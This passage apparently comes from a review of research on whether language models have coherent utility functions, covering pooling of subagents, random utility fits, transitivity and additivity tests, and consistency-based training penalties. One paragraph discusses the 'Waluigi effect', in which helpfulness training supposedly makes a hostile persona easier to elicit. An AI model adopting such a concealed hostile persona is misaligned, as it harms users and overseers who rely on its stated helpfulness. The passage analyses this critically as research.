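With two outcomes, this is impossible. If a member gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

So a member gains only if the pool assigns a higher probability than the member does to the outcome that member considers more likely. When two members disagree, the pool's probability always lies strictly between theirs, so the more confident member loses if both favour the same outcome, and both lose if they favour different ones.

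With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two members with equal weights have the distributions (0.19, 0.01, 0.80) and (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). The pool is about (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), because each of the first two outcomes has a probability of only 0.01 under one member's distribution. The third outcome rises from 0.80 to about 0.90, and each member gains about 0.03. Lee and colleagues claim that three outcomes are enough for any number of members. Their construction uses one more outcome than there are members, but the claim is correct, because one can divide the members into two camps and give everyone in a camp the same distribution.

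If the group averages the probabilities themselves, at least one member loses unless all the distributions are identical. The average is more spread out than the members' distributions typically are, so the weighted total of the members' gains is negative. In the example, the average is (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), and each member loses about 0.27.

Logarithmic pooling doesn't help everyone either. If two members have the distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), each gains only if the pool assigns that member's favourite outcome a probability above 0.8. No choice of weights does this for both members.

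A member can also gain from being in a group while its own subagents lose. The first member in the earlier example, (0.19, 0.01, 0.80), is itself the equal-weight pool of (0.76, 0.04, 0.20) and roughly (0.015, 0.001, 0.985). Splitting it this way doesn't change the overall pool if the two parts share its weight equally. The member gains 0.03, but its parts lose about 0.96 and 0.49. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so a contract that benefits David could be bad for every part of him.

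Different sets of members can also produce the same pool. If no outcome has probability zero, we can choose every member except the last freely and then solve for the last. Requiring every member to gain excludes some pools, such as one that gives every outcome the same probability. But if a pool allows every member to gain, so does any pool close enough to it. To find suitable members for a nearby pool, we multiply the probability each original member gives an outcome by the ratio of the nearby pool's probability for that outcome to the original pool's, then rescale each member's probabilities to sum to 1.

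It is also doubtful whether these gains are benefits in the ordinary sense. Someone who expects a flood but does not want one would "gain" from joining a group that made the flood more likely. The model avoids this only by assuming that subagents favour whatever they predict.

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful supposedly makes a hostile persona easier to bring out. They show that if a helpful member gains weight but the pool hardly changes, either members that pull the other way must also gain weight or members that pull the same way must lose some. Much of this conclusion comes from assuming that the pool hardly changes, although such training is meant to change the model's behaviour.

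Lee and colleagues also describe a special case in which only one member opposes the helpful one and no other member loses weight, and conclude that the opponent's weight must rise. But the weights sum to 1, so in this case the opponent's weight has to fall, and the theorem's conditions can't all hold. The conclusion would hold if the extra weight came from members that neither support nor oppose the helpful one, but the theorem's conditions rule this out. They present the model as a theoretical baseline and say that its members needn't correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network.

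## What measurements of language models show

The axioms are easier to test on a language model than on a person, because an experimenter can put thousands of choices to a model at little cost. Most recent tests build on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model's answers vary, they asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

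A random utility model accounts for such frequencies by letting the utility of an option fluctuate. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and each comparison draws both utilities independently from normal distributions. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

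where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the choices, then uses them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes came from four domains: lives saved among people of different religions, among people of different nationalities, and among animals of different species, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every combination.

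### What high accuracy leaves open

These figures show that one ranking predicts most forced choices. They are weak evidence about completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate a preferential gap. Suppose a model ranks 89 percent of pairs consistently and has gaps on the other 11 percent, where it answers at random. A perfect predictor would get all of the first group right and half of the second, for an accuracy of about 94.5 percent. If the model instead answered the second group by a fixed rule, even this small shortfall in accuracy would disappear.

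Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model can be decisive out of habit, and complete preferences can include frequent indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures completeness by how often a model answers with one of the listed options, but this measures whether the model follows the instructions.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models answer that two actions are equal or that the choice depends on something. It leaves these answers out of the rankings and reports their frequency separately. This is an improvement, but models may not give such answers when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a description of preferences that left some bundles unranked. In one check, two models almost never said they couldn't decide when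 that was the correct answer, although they answered every matched comparison that the description did settle. These preferences were supplied rather than the models' own. Still, a sweetening test, which improves one option slightly, would be safer than relying on models to report that they can't decide, because it needs only their choices.

High accuracy doesn't show that preferences are additive either. The fitted utility gives every outcome its own number, so it neither assumes nor tests additivity. Even a model that adds item values can be accurate when the preferences aren't additive. No additive utility represents the five-item ranking, but adding the item values 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22 still correctly predicts 492 of the 496 comparisons between bundles (99.2 percent).

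The utility scale depends on an assumption about the noise in a model's answers. Suppose a model picks A over B 84.1 percent of the time and C over D 97.7 percent of the time. If the noise follows a normal curve with equal variances, the second difference in utility is twice the first. Under the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, another common choice, it is 2.25 times the first. The curves are so similar that choice data seldom show clearly which fits better. With either curve, the unit of utility is set by the amount of noise, so the scale need not agree with one built from trade-offs or lotteries. If the model always gave the same answers, the data would show only how it ranks the options.

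Comparisons between experiences don't establish a zero point between good and bad ones, so locating it requires further evidence or assumptions. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues asked models which of two experiences had made them happier, then used a further technique to locate the zero.

### One ordering or several

If each option has one score, and the noise has the same distribution for every option, the choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B and B over C at least half the time picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time must pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. This is because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and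 a larger gap can't make the model less likely to pick the higher-scoring option.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this condition on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two American cities is larger and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs under four wordings and in both orders.

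The test statistic is the average amount by which the probability for A over C falls short of the required minimum. Some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from a fitted curve on which the chance of winning a comparison rises with the difference between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was larger than chance would produce for nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. The typical excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities but 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

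This result doesn't rule out all models that combine a single ranking with noise. The Thurstone model used by Mazeika and colleagues allows the variance to differ between outcomes, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of ½, ½ and 15½, the probability of choosing A over B is 84 percent, but the probability of choosing A over C is only 69 percent. The model can't produce a cycle, because the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, but Chawla and colleagues also found cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

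Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several orderings, much as a committee combines its members' rankings. If a model uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB for a third of its answers each, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which makes its majority preferences cyclic. The researchers fitted up to five orderings per model and task, each with its own scores and its own share of random answers. On held-out pairs, this mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Counts near five are less reliable, because the method recovered up to four orderings well from simulated data but did worse with five.

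A model with several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two of its orderings and as the 41st in the most common one, which is confusion about a fact. The mixture of orderings also can't fully explain the violations, because in eight combinations of model and task a single ordering fitted best and the violations still occurred.

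In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures more strictly. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation. Each model gave 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for 60 sets in all. They read the choice probabilities directly from the scores for the first word of the answer, so they didn't need repeated sampling.

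| Condition | Sets that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| One ordering agrees with at least half of the choices on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ordering agrees with at least 90 percent of the choices on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of orderings gives the exact probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Mixtures fit fewer sets than a single ordering because they must match how often a model makes each choice, not just which option it usually picks. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. In any mixture that matches these rates, at most 10 percent of the orderings put B above A and at most 10 percent put C above B, so at least 80 percent put A above C. If the model picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, its majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third, but no mixture fits all three rates.

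The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted are a special case of the ones in this test, since noisy scores and coin tosses are both ways of drawing an ordering at random. A mixture that predicts better than a single ordering is therefore not necessarily correct. But the two studies used different language models and questions, and the models in the second study did not reason before answering.

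Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 cases. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the first and the third condition, with nearly the same moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, so some of the coherence they report could come from the averaging.

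### Gambles and investments

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes. They also found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, which violates stationarity and so conflicts with a constant discount factor. Each option was a single payment, so these choices don't show whether utility is additive over time.

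*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested language models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't. One of the reasoning models, the small Qwen3-4B, chose a gamble over a sure amount almost exactly when the gamble's expected payoff in dollars was higher.

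This could be a preference, or the model could be doing a textbook calculation as if the question had a correct answer. The prompt can also easily change the behavior. When the prompt asked the model to take on a mild fear, the model stopped gambling altogether. Any utility function fitted to such choices therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that language models produce. A model gives every possible token a score, divides the scores by a setting called temperature, and picks a token with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. This is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each divided score and taking the highest. The answers to any one question therefore fit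 a random utility model automatically. The fit is evidence about preferences only if an option keeps its score when the rest of the question changes.

Buchanan and Foster tested how twelve language models choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected ones that were worse on both attributes. But moving an option to another position changed its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment changed the strength of preference between the first two. These effects mostly appeared when a model valued the options almost equally. Buchanan and Foster also report that all twelve models were risk averse, but this result assumes a quadratic utility function, which they don't test. Qwen3-4B was close to risk neutral when it reasoned before answering, so attitudes to risk may depend both on the model and on whether it reasons first.

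### Judgments about another person

A model may also have to estimate what someone else wants, for example when it books a flight. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for answers in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $250 and up to $420 for one listed at $340. The first offer leaves her $50 better off and the second $80. If the model is then asked how much the second flight's price could rise before she no longer preferred it, the consistent answer is $30.

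The measurements covered nine cases, with three descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no single set of dollar values fitted the average answers in any of the cases. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test rejected a single set in four of the nine. The remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons.

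These failures depend on the assumption that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. They don't come from assuming that an item's value is the sum of the values of its features, because each item could have any value. They also concern a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, and a model whose own preferences are consistent could still estimate another person's inconsistently.

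### Choices and effort

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences they had measured would motivate a model. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. The outcome was high in the model's ranking in one version and low in the other. Judges who couldn't see the outcome compared the two pieces of work.

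The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons against work on the same task without the appeal. The sponsor also made a difference, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

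Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found more agreement between words and behaviour. The preferences that models stated correlated with where they went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to talk about, though the correlation was weaker for some models and after small changes to the set-up. In the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, the largest models also named their highest-utility option in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions. In all these cases the model was choosing between options, whereas the incentive experiment tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. A utility function fitted to a model's choices gives no reason to assume that it does.

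### How to test additivity

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a language model's preferences are additive over bundles or attributes, though some come close. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of a good, and used such curves to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But each outcome contained only one good, so the curves don't show how a model values two goods together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines ten established choice tests to estimate the parameters of one utility function with social and environmental terms, but this doesn't test whether the function has the right form.

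A direct test could start with five outcomes that can all happen together, such as a library opening and a river being cleaned. The descriptions should contain no numbers, because the language model might just add them up. Asking about all 496 pairs of bundles ten times in each order would take 9,920 questions, about twice as many as Ford and colleagues put to each model. The experimenter would first check independence, then compare how well two random utility models predict held-out pairs. One would have a value for each of the five outcomes, and the other would have a separate value for each bundle. If the second predicted clearly better, that would mean the outcomes interact. An additive model can predict almost perfectly and still be wrong, so the experimenter should also repeat the questions in any set of comparisons where each outcome appears equally often in the preferred and rejected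 bundles, as in the finite test.

For attributes such as rent, size and location, a researcher could look for the rent reduction that makes up for losing a room and check whether it is the same in every location. As the rent falls, the model should pick the smaller flat more often. If the frequency rises steeply through 50 percent, the model is nearly indifferent between the flats at the rent where it crosses. If the frequency stays near 50 percent over a wide range of rents, the model may have a gap in its preferences, in which case no single reduction makes up for the room.

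### Training models to be consistent

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train models. A developer can measure violations of a theorem's axioms from the model's answers, without human labels, and penalize those violations in training. Andrews chooses theorems that apply to finite sets of answers.

In the simplest case, which concerns probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book can guarantee per dollar staked. For someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, the penalty is 15 cents.

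The next case uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread:

- When an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves.
- When an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $8, so the first purchase implies that 2 apples and 4 loaves are better, and the second implies the opposite. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such reversals, including those that arise over a longer chain of purchases. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when they maximize some utility function that always rises with more goods.

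Researchers measure how serious a violation is by shrinking the budgets in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here the budgets must shrink to 80 percent of their original size, so the score is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5. Andrews notes that these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that tests with more of both may reveal more violations.

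Afriat's theorem allows any utility function, additive or not. Andrews's third case, which comes closer to additivity, uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about buying payoffs in different states of the world, such as a dollar if it rains. If an agent buys more of the rain payoff and less of the dry-weather payoff in one market than in another, rain payoffs can't be relatively more expensive in the first market. The full axiom extends this to longer lists of such comparisons, in which every state and every market occurs equally often on both sides, much like the cancellation conditions. The axiom holds exactly when the purchases maximize expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function with diminishing returns. Andrews also discusses an extension that lets utility differ between states, which would test for a general sum with one term per state.

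Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model can still have terrible goals, so these penalties can only supplement other training. The penalties may also remove preferential gaps. If the two purchases of apples and bread are combined, the model has wasted money, because buying 6 apples and 2 loaves the first time and 2 apples and 6 loaves the second would have given it 8 of each instead of 6. If the purchases are for two different people, the model may be unable to rank the bundles, and each person still gets one no worse than any other the model could afford. The penalty is 0.2 in both cases, so training on it would push a model towards complete preferences even where a designer would prefer it to report that it can't compare the options.
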